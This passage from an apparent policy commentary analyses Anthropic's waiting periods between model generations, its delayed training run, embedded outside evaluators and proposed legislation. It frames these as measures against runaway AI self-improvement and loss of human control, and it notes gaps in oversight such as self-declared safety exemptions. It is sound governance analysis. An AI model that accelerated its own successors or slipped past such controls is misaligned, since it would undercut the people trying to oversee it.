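If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did, the company does in 14 days with the old model what it could have done in seven with the new one, so it loses seven days. The table shows other cases. These figures are illustrations, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic published them.

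| Pace with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR found a nearly twofold gain from working with AI compared to working without it. If a single new model accounted for that entire gain, Anthropic's rule would delay its successor by about a week. A 60-day wait would delay the successor by 42 days, equal to the slack in the 2023 buffer, only if each new model made research more than three times as fast as the last one did. The delay grows as models contribute more to research, which suits a rule meant to prevent runaway improvement, but it can never exceed the waiting period.

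Häggström makes a similar calculation for the full form of self-improvement. He assumes that humans lose control after six more generations of models and that no progress takes place during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then postpone the loss of control by 84 days. He considers these assumptions generous to Anthropic and its offer wholly inadequate. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal period would delay the loss of control by about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. With 14-day waits, a one-year delay would take 26 generations.

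The waiting period also gives testers time to examine a model before it has any influence on its successors, a benefit that Häggström's calculation leaves out. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for full tests and a decision, so 14 days would cover less than half of that work unless the tests had become much quicker. A wait of 60 days would leave a month to act on the results.

#### Anthropic's delayed training run

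Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The delay came before training began, and no capability test required it, though its minimum length happens to match the 42 days of slack in Anthropic's 2023 buffer. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

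Postponing a run protects the weights in a way that the waiting period does not, because there are no weights to steal until training starts. Anthropic used the time to build safeguards. According to Mathur, it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. The old policy would have required these measures during a pause. RAND thought the urgent measures would take a year, about nine times as long as the six-week delay, so the delay can be enough only because Anthropic had done much of the work beforehand.

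The next model may also arrive less than six weeks late. If researchers continue to improve their methods at the average rate in Anthropic's 2024 estimate, 2.8x a year, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 11 percent less computation to reach the same result. Moving staff from training teams to safety work reduces how much of the delay is made up.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI adopted safety reviews at each stage. Such reviews slow a developer only if the reviewers find a problem and can hold the model back. A waiting period applies to every frontier model whatever the tests show, so it helps against dangers the tests miss but wastes time when a model is harmless.

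### Checking a slowdown from outside

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The commentary accepts that the run was delayed, because the prospectus filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus is good evidence of a delay, but it does not confirm the dates or show how much the delay slowed the company's research.

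Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic did hold back general release of some newer models until it had improved its misuse classifiers. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds were due to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

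Anthropic had given up more time earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If so, companies will sometimes give up real competitive advantage without a binding promise. But outsiders can't rely much on voluntary delays, because companies can also choose not to delay.

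The exemptions from the waiting period are harder to check than the dates. Anthropic may use a new model immediately for alignment, security and safety work, and decides for itself which projects qualify. Much of this research can also advance AI capabilities. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code can make a model safer and also make the next training run more efficient. Staff who want to use the best available model have an incentive to describe their project as safety work. Removing the exemptions would solve this problem, but it would also deny safety researchers the strongest model during the two weeks set aside for examining it.

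Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In the September essay he wrote that they could check in detail whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Such evaluators could look at training schedules, see which model a research team is using, and question whether a project belongs under the safety exemption. Anthropic committed to the arrangement and has begun working with evaluators. In October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

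The evaluators' main limitation is that they cannot stop a company from shortening a waiting period or declaring its safeguards sufficient. They can only object and report the breach. They also have to judge whether a project is really about safety, which may depend on how its results are used months later. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by letting regulators block the release, internal use or training of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable. It would also require companies to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model. A regulator with these powers could enforce a waiting period and decide what is exempt from it.

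Placing evaluators inside one company does not slow its rivals. Anthropic had earlier suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's conditions were participation by the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down. The November measures partly answer his criticism, since Anthropic adopted them without waiting for anyone else. But it reserved the longer and more effective waiting period for a law that would also apply to its rivals.

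Support for such a law is uncertain. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the September essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

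Even a national law might not be enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that safety probably depends on an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

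Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because a pause would delay the benefits. He and Lifland disagree largely about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. If it would take a year or two of extra work, American companies could slow down and perhaps still stay ahead. If it would take many years, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would have to recur through many generations of models, and China would have to slow down too.
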